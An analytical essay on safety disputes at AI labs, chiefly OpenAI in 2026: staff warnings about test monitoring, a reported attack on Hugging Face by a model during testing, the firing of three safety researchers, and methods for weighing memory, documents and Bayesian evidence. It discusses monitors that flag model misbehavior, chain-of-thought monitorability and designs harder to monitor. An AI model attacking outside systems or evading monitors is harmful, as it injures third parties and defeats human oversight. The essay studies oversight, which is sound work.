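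OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has channels for reporting them, and acts promptly when outside researchers find flaws. He conceded that the company needed to improve its safety work faster as its models became more capable, and said it had slowed some development and was changing how it did research and testing (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). In that reply, he did not deny that the emails existed or that executives had answered them in this way. His claim about acting promptly conflicts with what independent security researchers told the Times. They had found flaws that exposed staff communications, internal code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and said OpenAI at first disregarded them.

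### Would closer monitoring have prevented the attack?

Without a list of the measures the employees wanted, people outside OpenAI can't judge whether those measures would have prevented the attack. They can only ask whether closer monitoring of tests in general would have prevented it.

In a letter published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) on 10 August, members of Congress wrote that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI said on 29 October that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If someone had received such a warning in July and stopped the test, Hugging Face would probably have escaped harm.

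The replay is a fairly easy test, however, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. OpenAI was also assessing its own monitors. Staff may ignore a monitor that raises many false alarms, and a flag is useful only if someone is willing to interrupt a test that executives want finished quickly.

Brockman has since said that OpenAI underestimated its models' skill at hacking, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. This could count against the two employees, since monitors designed for weaker models might have missed the attack. But it could also support them, since one of their complaints was that OpenAI was not properly gauging how advanced its models were, which is close to the mistake Brockman described.

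Monitoring also addresses only part of the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told the Times that the company had poor security controls and had trained its models carelessly, which left them inclined to do dangerous things. A good monitor can catch misbehavior but does not remove that inclination. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, so neglect at OpenAI alone cannot be the whole explanation. All four companies may have neglected the same thing, and Kokotajlo thought the others were not much better than OpenAI.

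Closer monitoring would very likely have shortened the attack and might well have prevented it. The case for the Bard reviewers' advice is weaker, because nobody has reported an injury that following it would have prevented.

### Older complaints about security

The two emails followed years of complaints about a different kind of security. Five people familiar with the matter described those complaints in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some employees had told its leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain its technology fairly easily. Some of these employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

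The 2026 emails were about what OpenAI's models might do during tests, but these employees were worried about people getting into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) can now search it. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain its models' weights (parameters).

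In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Several former employees said they were not surprised. He has not been convicted. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The alleged document search is closer to what staff had complained about than the recording device, which has little to do with code repositories.

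OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told AsiaOne that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". One of those actions came in August, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack is more likely than the complaints to have prompted the move, since OpenAI had disclosed the attack the month before, while the first complaints were several years old.

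Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was giving an opinion about the industry, not describing a particular decision, but his view matches what the two employees say executives told them.

### The three dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni worked on that investigation too. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang, a programme manager, helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured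 arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

When the dismissals became public on 1 October, OpenAI said the three safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

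#### Leaks

On 1 September the technology site The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model, that might make models harder to monitor. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source and say they do not know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to agree limits on such designs with other companies. That is plausible but not conclusive, since someone opposed to a design might also leak it to create public pressure.

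OpenAI's public statements accuse the three of mishandling information, which is a broader accusation than leaking it to the press. Balesni wrote that in his exit call, OpenAI implied he had leaked intellectual property by "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared any. The letter also mentions a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo. The three say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

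*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the information may have been unrelated to the incidents that OpenAI had been slow to disclose, and a company could have a legitimate reason to protect it, especially one facing complaints about lax security.

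#### Contact with outside evaluators

Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that it did not tell him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, only six days of access for their investigation, so they probably depended heavily on their contacts inside the company.

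OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether the dismissals were linked to METR. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), it alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR. But *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group. That suggests at least some of the alleged mishandling occurred in that work, which supports Korbak's account of what he was told. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak sent it, declined to comment.

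Details that came out later in October included that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

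Disappearing messages look suspicious because they destroy the record that could show whether anything sensitive passed between the two organisations. That record might also have cleared the researchers. But disappearing messages are an ordinary precaution, and Ilya Sutskever had taken a similar one with his 2023 memo. Using them may have broken a company rule, but it does not prove that the researchers shared secrets. The researchers do not mention the chats in their letter.

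#### Normal working practice

OpenAI says its policies were clear and that the researchers broke them more than once. Korbak and colleagues reply that they followed "the working norms of the time", and that nobody at OpenAI will know what is allowed if people can be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier.

In Korbak's defense, they write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went, and that he "made every effort" to follow them. That wording would still be true if he had broken a rule by mistake. In Balesni's defense, they write that he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. By their account, then, he did share some materials, and his case may depend on whether he removed enough.

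Wang's case has no obvious connection with evaluators. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. According to her, the executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. If this is true, OpenAI should have her request to IT and her message to the executive, and either would be far better evidence than both sides' public statements.

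OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, since employers often avoid discussing dismissals to protect people's privacy or prepare for a lawsuit. But Balesni has publicly invited the company to send its specific concerns to the researchers in writing, so protecting his privacy is no reason to withhold those concerns from him.

The two sides hardly disagree about policy. The researchers asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors in the company, keep its models monitorable, and let its staff talk openly with other safety researchers. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Even if that is true, the dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators, because nobody has told them which conversations broke the rules.

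Critics called the three researchers whistleblowers before any of them had spoken publicly. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, pointed out that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who share information with private groups or the press. He thought the law probably should not protect those outside disclosures. The researchers' main defence is that they say talking to outsiders was part of their jobs, so it does not depend on whistleblower protection. They could make that defence openly after OpenAI gave up most of its restrictive exit agreements in 2024.

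### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties took an interest in the attack at first. On 3 August, Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to brief their cybersecurity subcommittee, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later, Casar, a Texas Democrat, and other members asked how the attack had unfolded, "including any potential negligence".

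OpenAI answered on 31 August, pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports, and the assessments by METR and Redwood. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Greg Casar's office called the company's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning".

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

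The lawmakers noted that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' emails. This is a serious omission because the lawmakers had asked about negligence, and a written warning about monitoring was clearly relevant. However, whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the emails.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Unlike a letter from individual members, a subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Either inquiry could produce the emails in full, much as discovery in *Musk v. Altman* produced the founders' messages.

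### OpenAI's calls for a slower pace

During the same months, OpenAI also took steps that suggest it did not simply ignore its staff. After the attack, it paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

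Six days later, Altman joined Dario Amodei in calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI said it would delay its first public share sale (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). OpenAI also announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to the House Democrats' letter, the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October. These decisions were more than publicity, because cancelling a launch and delaying a share sale are expensive.

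But OpenAI was still moving ahead in some areas. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days before Pachocki's essay, while its leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for whistleblowers, says OpenAI's own technical paper describes Astra as harder to monitor. On 8 September OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, warned that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

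On 12 September Altman said that giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees was "a great idea". Less than three weeks later OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) complained that Altman was calling for a slowdown to protect humanity while firing "the very people hired to keep us safe". Altman could sincerely want more outside scrutiny and still insist that OpenAI decide what outsiders see, but evaluators would then learn only what the company chose to show them.

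OpenAI's leaders eventually agreed with many of their staff about the pace. After the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI, signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for slower development. According to the researchers, Wang had coined the term "pacing". Altman himself called for a slowdown within about two months of the petition. The attack itself may have persuaded him, and all the pauses and cancellations described here came after it.

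The two requests for caution also differed in which companies they could delay. An industry-wide slowdown would hold back OpenAI's rivals as well. In their emails, the two employees asked for more care in OpenAI's own tests, and any delay would have affected only OpenAI.

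## How well the seven disputes are documented

The two OpenAI employees put their 2026 warning in writing, but the public knows only what The New York Times reported about it. Many of the founders' emails from 2017 are public, yet people still disagree about what the founders intended.

| Dispute | Best record from the time | Main later account | Witness's interest | Still contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
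| Founders, 2017 | Emails; Brockman's journal | Musk's and Brockman's testimony | Musk owned a rival; Brockman's OpenAI stake was worth about $30 billion | Whether Musk's partners misled him |
| Achiam and Musk, 2018 | The trophy, which has no reported date | Achiam's testimony | OpenAI shares worth over $10 million | Musk's tone and his plans for safety |
| Microsoft deal and Anthropic, 2019–20 | The contract; Amodei's notes, some of them written later | Amodei's interviews | He runs a rival | Whether Altman denied that a term existed |
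| Bard, 2023 | Internal messages that Bloomberg saw | Two unnamed people; Gennai's statements | Unknown for the two; Gennai was defending her own conduct | What Gennai changed in the risk assessment |
| Altman's removal, 2023 | Sutskever's memo; the board's announcement | Testimony of Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley | Murati and Sutskever had founded AI companies; Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI | Whether Altman knowingly misled people |
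| Resignations, 2024 | Exit papers; Leike's 2023 email | Leike's posts; unnamed staff; Campbell's testimony | Leike joined Anthropic; some unnamed staff feared losing equity | How much computing power the team got; what Altman knew about the exit terms |
| Warnings and dismissals, 2026 | Emails that the Times saw | The two employees; the three researchers' letter | The researchers were defending their reputations | Whether OpenAI acted on the emails; why it dismissed the three |

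The exit agreements are the best documented part of any of these disputes, because reporters obtained copies and Altman had signed some of them. The alleged change to Bard's risk assessment is among the worst documented, because the allegation depends on two unnamed people and neither version of the assessment is public.

Documents have settled what companies put into contracts and what the founders asked of one another. Most of the points still in dispute are about what someone said in conversation, knew or intended, which people seldom write down.

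### What people remember of a conversation

Much of the evidence is therefore someone's memory of a conversation, often from years earlier. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), two psychologists who reviewed the research for use in legal settings, estimated that people can recall 0 to 20% of a conversation in detail minutes to weeks later. People remember the gist much better than the exact words.

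In *MEMCONS*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2023) tested whether taking notes helps people remember a conversation. Twenty-one pairs of people each held a conversation. One person in each pair wrote a memo about it straight afterwards, and a week later both said aloud what they could remember. The researchers divided each conversation into "idea units", the smallest pieces with their own meaning, and counted how many each person recalled.

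*Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (Somers, 2023) reports that note-takers' memos contained 24% of the ideas from their conversations and were 91% accurate. A week later, the note-takers recalled 18% of the ideas and their partners 13%, with about equal accuracy. Only 4.7% of the ideas were accurately recalled by both partners.

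That last figure matters whenever one person describes a conversation and the other doesn't remember it, as with Amodei's account of confronting Altman over the Microsoft contract. It is normal for only one person to remember a detail, so Altman's lack of memory is weak evidence that Amodei is wrong, though it still counts for something because people are less likely to forget a confrontation than a chat.

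The note-takers also recalled 46% of the ideas they had written down but only 9% of those they had not. A witness whose testimony matches his own notes may be remembering the notes, so the testimony and the notes should not count as separate evidence.

How much people remember of a conversation also depends on their part in it. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) studied 20 three-person groups of students and other young adults. Two people talked for five minutes while the third sat nearby playing computer chess, and they rotated until each pair had talked. Everyone then watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics and took a surprise memory test. People recalled about 30% of what they had said themselves, 23% of what the other person had said to them and 12% of what they had overheard. All three members of a group recalled the same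 idea only 2.9% of the time. But what people did recall was mostly accurate, at about 96% for conversations they took part in and 92.5% for those they overheard.

At the 2018 staff meeting, Achiam and Musk talked while most of the 50 or 60 others listened. Many of those listeners could have forgotten the exchange by 2026, so the lack of any public contradiction supports Achiam less than it might seem to. But they were presumably paying more attention than someone playing chess, and Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin found that people remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than ordinary ones. An insult from the co-chair is the sort of remark they would remember. They were more likely to forget what Musk said about his plans for Tesla, which was more ordinary but also more important.

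It is reasonable to trust the general meaning of most quotations from private conversations in these disputes, but unwise to base an argument on their exact wording, because even a vivid memory can be wrong in its details. John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, testified in 1973 that Nixon had told an aide "a million dollars is no problem" on 13 March. Tape recordings later showed that the conversation took place on 21 March and that Nixon had used different words, though he did say that he knew where to get a million dollars in cash. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the tapes with Dean's testimony and found it self-serving and wrong in many details but right about the fundamentals.

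People also mistake their own conclusions for things they heard. In one experiment that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe, only 56% of the statements people attributed to their partner were accurate, and some of the rest were inferences that nobody had said. Amodei wrote that Brockman said he wanted "money and power", which Brockman disputes. Both could be sincere if Amodei wrote down what he took Brockman to mean.

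Later events can also change what people remember. AP reported that Altman told the jury the founders started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". The clearest early record of that worry is the email Sutskever and Brockman sent in September 2017, almost two years after OpenAI began, when they were resisting Musk. Altman may be right, since the founders were already worried about Google in 2015, but he may also be remembering a concern from the quarrel with Musk as a reason for starting OpenAI.

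These experiments are a limited guide to the trial. The people in the group study were talking about music, television and living in Nashville, and had no money at stake. They also had to remember for minutes or days, not years. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin found that accuracy does not seem to fall much with time, because people leave out what they are unsure of. That is less reassuring in court, where a lawyer asks about particular details and expects an answer. Prompting helps people remember more but makes their reports less accurate.

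### What the documents leave out

Written records avoid most of these problems, but they can be quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers and OpenAI quoted Brockman's journal to opposite effect. OpenAI marked Musk's quotations in blue within longer passages, so readers could see what his lawyers had left out, and used red for phrases it wanted to emphasise. Its commentary also quotes a ranking in which Brockman put a b-corp with "appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third. OpenAI left that ranking out of the extract, so readers can't check its context.

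Opponents in a lawsuit correct each other's quotations only when the missing words help their own side. Neither Musk nor OpenAI had much reason to restore an omitted line about how OpenAI tested its models if it had no bearing on Musk's donations. Even taken together, their quotations may therefore omit material that matters to the history of safety.

Private notes usually record one side of a conversation more fully than the other. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin cite a study of experienced investigators who took supposedly verbatim notes while interviewing children about possible abuse. Compared with audio recordings, the notes lacked 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the investigators said. The investigators almost never invented anything. If Amodei and Brockman took notes in the same way, they would have preserved other people's answers and lost many of their own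 questions. That could mislead readers, because "I don't remember" means something different in reply to an accusation than in reply to a friendly question.

People are not always candid in private messages either. In February 2023 Altman texted Musk, "You're my hero," and added that it hurt when Musk attacked OpenAI in public, according to Fortune (2026). Musk apologised for being hurtful but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman may have meant the compliment, but he was also trying to calm a powerful critic. Musk's reply shows that he gave safety as his reason for criticising OpenAI a year before he sued, but not that it was his only reason. He also founded a competing company in 2023.

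Some evidence never reaches the public. OpenAI's exit agreements kept former employees quiet for about five years, and people sometimes set their messages to disappear. Sutskever's memo survived as a court exhibit even though he sent it in a disappearing email, but nobody knows how many other messages were lost. The lost messages are probably not a random sample, because people are most careful to delete what they least want others to read.

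### Interested witnesses and unnamed ones

Many of the named witnesses owned shares in OpenAI or worked for a competitor. A financial interest suggests which way someone might slant an account, but not by how much. An account is more credible if the witness said the same thing before acquiring the interest, as Leike did in his 2023 email to board members. It is also more credible if it hurts the side the witness supports. Campbell, for example, conceded as Musk's witness that OpenAI probably handled safety better than Musk's own company.

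The size of a financial interest can also be hard to establish. In Local News Matters' account, the questions about Achiam's shares stop at $10 million, so we know only a minimum value.

Readers can't make any of these checks on unnamed sources. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a Times passage saying that the two employees who described the 2026 emails were "not authorized to speak publicly on sensitive matters". That is a good reason to withhold their names, but without the names the public doesn't know what jobs they did, whether they still work at OpenAI or whether they had quarrelled with the executives they wrote to.

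The same Times report also quotes a named critic, Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security. He said OpenAI's security was roughly what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than protecting its own systems, as 杨 reported. Because Saxe is named, readers can see that he should know the subject and that his company might gain if other businesses worried about security.

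The number of unnamed sources in an article can also mislead readers about how well it supports each claim. AsiaOne cites five people on the years of complaints about OpenAI's security. Only two of its sources described the company's recent change of strategy. Only one said that Thibault Sottiaux had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work, so that figure is much less certain than the complaints. The claim that OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work is better supported, because both the company and one of the five made it.

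### What a court adds and leaves out

Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The reporter had seen no single decisive document in two weeks of testimony.

Cross-examination helps test an account because an opponent chooses the questions. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he had little first-hand knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo incident, which he had presented as fact in his memo. No newspaper interview with anyone involved in these disputes has produced such a damaging admission about the quality of the evidence. Nobody has cross-examined Gennai or the two Bard reviewers.

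A lawyer's aim is to win, however, and a hostile question can make an honest witness look evasive. Musk complained to OpenAI's lawyer that his questions were "designed to trick me", according to AP. But cross-examination was also how the jury learned that Musk had overstated his donations by more than $60 million.

Gonzalez Rogers gave Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft each a fixed number of hours, and court staff tracked the time they used. Any time a lawyer spent on AI safety left less for the donations. On the last day of testimony, OpenAI called two experts on nonprofits and a forensic accountant. One of them told the jury that 92% of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries, which was relevant to whether OpenAI had behaved like a normal charity. The case did not turn on whether Achiam had been right about the danger of a race.

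The rules of evidence do not fully reflect what psychologists know about memory either. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues point out that US courts apply the same rules to a witness who took part in a conversation and one who overheard it, although the overhearers in their experiment remembered about half as much as the participants. Jurors may allow for this difference, but nobody has tested whether they allow enough.

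The jury never had to decide whose history to believe, because both sides had agreed in advance to a verdict form that put the time limits first, as The Ringer (2026) explains.

### How much the trophy can prove

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies how likely each possible explanation seemed beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then divides each result by the sum of these results so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. In symbols, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E), where H is an explanation and E is the evidence.

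Suppose someone has read what Achiam and Musk said about the 2018 meeting but has not heard of the trophy. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| What happened | Belief before | Chance of such a trophy | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk insulted Achiam with the word "jackass" | 40% | 5% | 2.00% | 71% |
| Musk used the word in a friendly remark | 30% | 2.5% | 0.75% | 27% |
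| Musk did not use the word | 30% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 2% |

The chances in the third column are low because few insults at work lead to a trophy. Only the relative size of the three chances affects the final beliefs, which would be the same if all three were ten times smaller.

On these numbers, the trophy nearly rules out the version in which Musk never used the word, because colleagues would have had little reason to choose a donkey. It is weaker evidence about whether he meant the word as an insult or in a friendly way, since they might have made the same joke about a mild remark. Someone who began with a 10% belief in the insult, 30% in the friendly remark and 60% in neither would end at about 36%, 55% and 9%, so the friendly remark would replace "neither" as the most likely version.

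The Verge published a photograph of the trophy, and a newspaper had described it in 2023. Both reports are of the same object, so the trophy counts only once. The 2023 article predates the lawsuit, which is one reason to keep the 0.2% so low.

The same person might also want to know whether Musk planned to build AGI at Tesla without taking safety seriously, and might start by thinking the chance is 50%. Musk might be slightly quicker to lose his temper at a researcher's question about safety if his plan was careless, so the person could put the chance of the trophy at 3% if the plan was careless and 2.5% if it was careful. Their estimate would then rise from 50% to about 55%. If Musk was equally likely to lose his temper in either case, it would stay at 50%.

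The words "for safety" in the inscription hardly change this. Achiam's colleagues knew what he had asked about, but nothing in the inscription suggests they knew what Musk would have done at Tesla. A budget or hiring plan from 2018 would be much better evidence, but neither the testimony nor the reported exhibits include one. If a plan with no safety staff were four times as likely under a careless approach as under a careful one, finding such a plan would raise the probability of a careless approach from 50% to 80%.

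### Which disputes become public

Six of the seven disputes took place at OpenAI and one at Google, but these counts do not show how many disputes each company had. The public learned about most of the seven because somebody sued, resigned or leaked information. One OpenAI co-founder was rich enough to pursue a long lawsuit and also owned a competitor. OpenAI's board publicly fired the chief executive, and former employees gave the company's exit papers to reporters. The dispute over Google's Bard became public through leaks alone.

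Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies each had 20 serious safety disputes. If a lawsuit and several resignations exposed ten at the first company, and leaks exposed one at the second, the first would look far worse even if both had behaved the same way. None of the seven disputes took place inside Anthropic, Meta or xAI, but that is weak evidence that their staff had no safety disputes.

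The lawsuit also affected which OpenAI disputes are well documented. Musk was at OpenAI in 2017 and his claims depended on what the founders had told him, so lawyers on both sides searched the records from those months closely. He had left the board by the time Amodei fell out with Altman, and the best account of that quarrel comes from one man's notes.

Warnings that managers accept are probably the hardest to find, because an employee who gets the extra month of testing he asked for has no reason to sue, resign or call a reporter. A rare exception is the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, which Murati reportedly made sure went ahead. Outsiders probably learned of it only because the board fired Altman and Musk sued.

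## Whether the warnings changed what the companies did

A warning that managers accept may never become public, so nobody can use the public record to count how many warnings succeeded. It can still show whether a particular warning had an effect, provided readers keep apart four questions that people often run together:

- Did the warning reach someone who could act on it?
- Did it change a decision?
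- Does it explain why somebody left or lost their job?
- Was it correct?

Whether a warning was correct, whether it changed a company's decision, and whether the company punished the employee who gave it are separate questions. A company can delay a launch over a false alarm, or carry on despite a correct warning because nobody with the power to act received it. It can also have an unrelated reason for dismissing an employee who warned it. Jan Leike's 2023 email reached OpenAI board members and matches the reasons he gave for resigning a year later, but there is no sign that it changed a decision. That doesn't show whether he was right about the company's priorities.

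### The counterfactual test

A warning is decisive if the company, with the same rivals, launch date and test results, would have made a different decision without it. A warning can fail this test even if everyone in the room listened to it.

The test gives odd results when several people give the same warning. Suppose Google had cancelled Bard's launch on the advice of its two reviewers, and that either could have persuaded it alone. Removing one reviewer would have changed nothing, so neither would count as decisive. It makes more sense to ask what Google would have done if both had kept quiet.

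A warning can also change when a company acts but not what it does. Vox's first article on OpenAI's exit terms may be an example, since Jason Kwon said his team had already noticed the problem.

### Process tracing

Nobody can observe what the company would have done if the employee had stayed silent. Political scientists who study single events often handle this problem with process tracing, in which they work out what evidence a causal explanation would have left if it were true, and then look for it.

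A hoop test is one that a true explanation must pass. If a warning caused a decision, for example, the warning must have come first and the person who decided must have known about it. An explanation that fails is almost certainly false, but passing proves little because many false explanations also pass. A smoking gun is evidence that would be hard to account for unless the explanation were true, such as minutes in which an executive postpones a launch and gives an employee's warning as the reason. Finding such evidence nearly proves the explanation, but its absence proves little because executives seldom write such things down. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) describes passing a hoop test as necessary for keeping a hypothesis and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient.

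Evidence is rarely conclusive, but Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much each kind should count. This example uses invented numbers and assumes the reader starts out 50% sure that a warning was decisive.

| Test | Chance of the trace if the warning was decisive | Chance if it was not | Belief if the trace turns up | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop (the executive had read the warning) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
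| Smoking gun (minutes give it as the reason) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The reliability of the last column depends on how thoroughly the records were searched. Lawyers searched the founders' emails from 2017 thoroughly, so the absence of a trace there is evidence. Nobody outside Google has searched its records on Bard, so the absence of a trace there is weaker evidence.

### The tests applied

| Warning | Did it reach someone who could act? | Trace that would show an effect | What the public record has |
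|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Brockman on Musk's control, 2017 | Yes | A change to the ownership plan | Musk withdrew his offer nine minutes after their email |
| Achiam on racing, 2018 | Yes | Safety staff or a slower timetable at Tesla | Nothing |
| Amodei on the Microsoft contract, 2019 | Yes | Successive drafts, with the merger veto removed | Altman's agreement to the demand; by Amodei's account, a veto anyway |
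| Two reviewers on Bard, 2023 | Their manager, but perhaps not the committee | A later launch, or conditions taken from their draft | A launch with conditions; no draft |
| Murati and Sutskever on Altman, 2023 | Yes | A vote soon after the memo | A vote to dismiss him, which the board reversed within days |
| Leike's team on computing power, 2023–24 | Yes | More processors for the team | Refusals, by the account of unnamed sources |
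| Two employees on monitoring, 2026 | Yes | New monitoring before the July attack | Nothing new, by the employees' account |

Only the warnings about Musk's control and about Altman clearly changed a major decision, and in both cases someone who gave the warning also had the power to block or make the decision. Musk did not accept Sutskever and Brockman's argument, but he needed them for his new company, so their refusal of his terms ended the plan. In 2023 the three independent directors could not outvote Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on a board of six, so they needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman. It is less clear whether Mira Murati's complaints were decisive. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from her, but he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

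The first of these warnings concerned who would control AGI and the second was largely about honesty, so neither was mainly about how a system would behave. The best candidate for a warning that decided whether a model was tested is a much smaller intervention. Murati checked Altman's claim that GPT-4 Turbo could skip its safety review, and by her account the review then went ahead.

Dario Amodei also won an early argument at OpenAI, which put his "merge and assist" promise into its charter in 2018. This shows he had some influence, though OpenAI has not yet had to keep the promise. He later lost an argument over the Microsoft contract, but his objections might still have softened a clause that was once harsher. Only earlier drafts of the contract could show whether they did.

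Google's committee attached conditions to Bard's launch, such as stronger guardrails, and the reviewers may have inspired some of them. They cannot have inspired the "experimental" label, because Google had already called Bard that in February, before they wrote their March assessment. Their original draft would show whether they had asked for any of the other conditions.

#### Departures and dismissals

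Achiam's warning can't explain Musk's departure, because Musk had already decided to go when he heard it. Achiam interrupted Musk's farewell speech to give the warning, according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026).

Leike's resignation is the best-explained departure because his complaint was on record a year before he left. The dispute over safety terms was one of several reasons the Amodeis left.

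The three dismissals in 2026 are the hardest to explain. The researchers worked on monitoring and outside audits, so OpenAI's managers certainly knew their views and could have dismissed them for those views. The researchers also handled a lot of information, so they could have mishandled some of it, as OpenAI claims. According to Forlini, the researchers wrote that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. Either step would fit the researchers' account, but a company honestly worried about leaks might do the same. A message from whoever ordered the dismissals would be much better evidence.

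#### Effects that came later or elsewhere

A warning that fails inside one company may still have an effect outside it. The dispute over the Microsoft contract helped lead to the founding of Anthropic, which published a scaling policy that other companies imitated, though Amodei might have left anyway because of his feud with Brockman. Such effects can also harm safety. OpenAI reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT because of rumours about Anthropic's chatbot, which is the opposite of what the safety staff had wanted in 2019.

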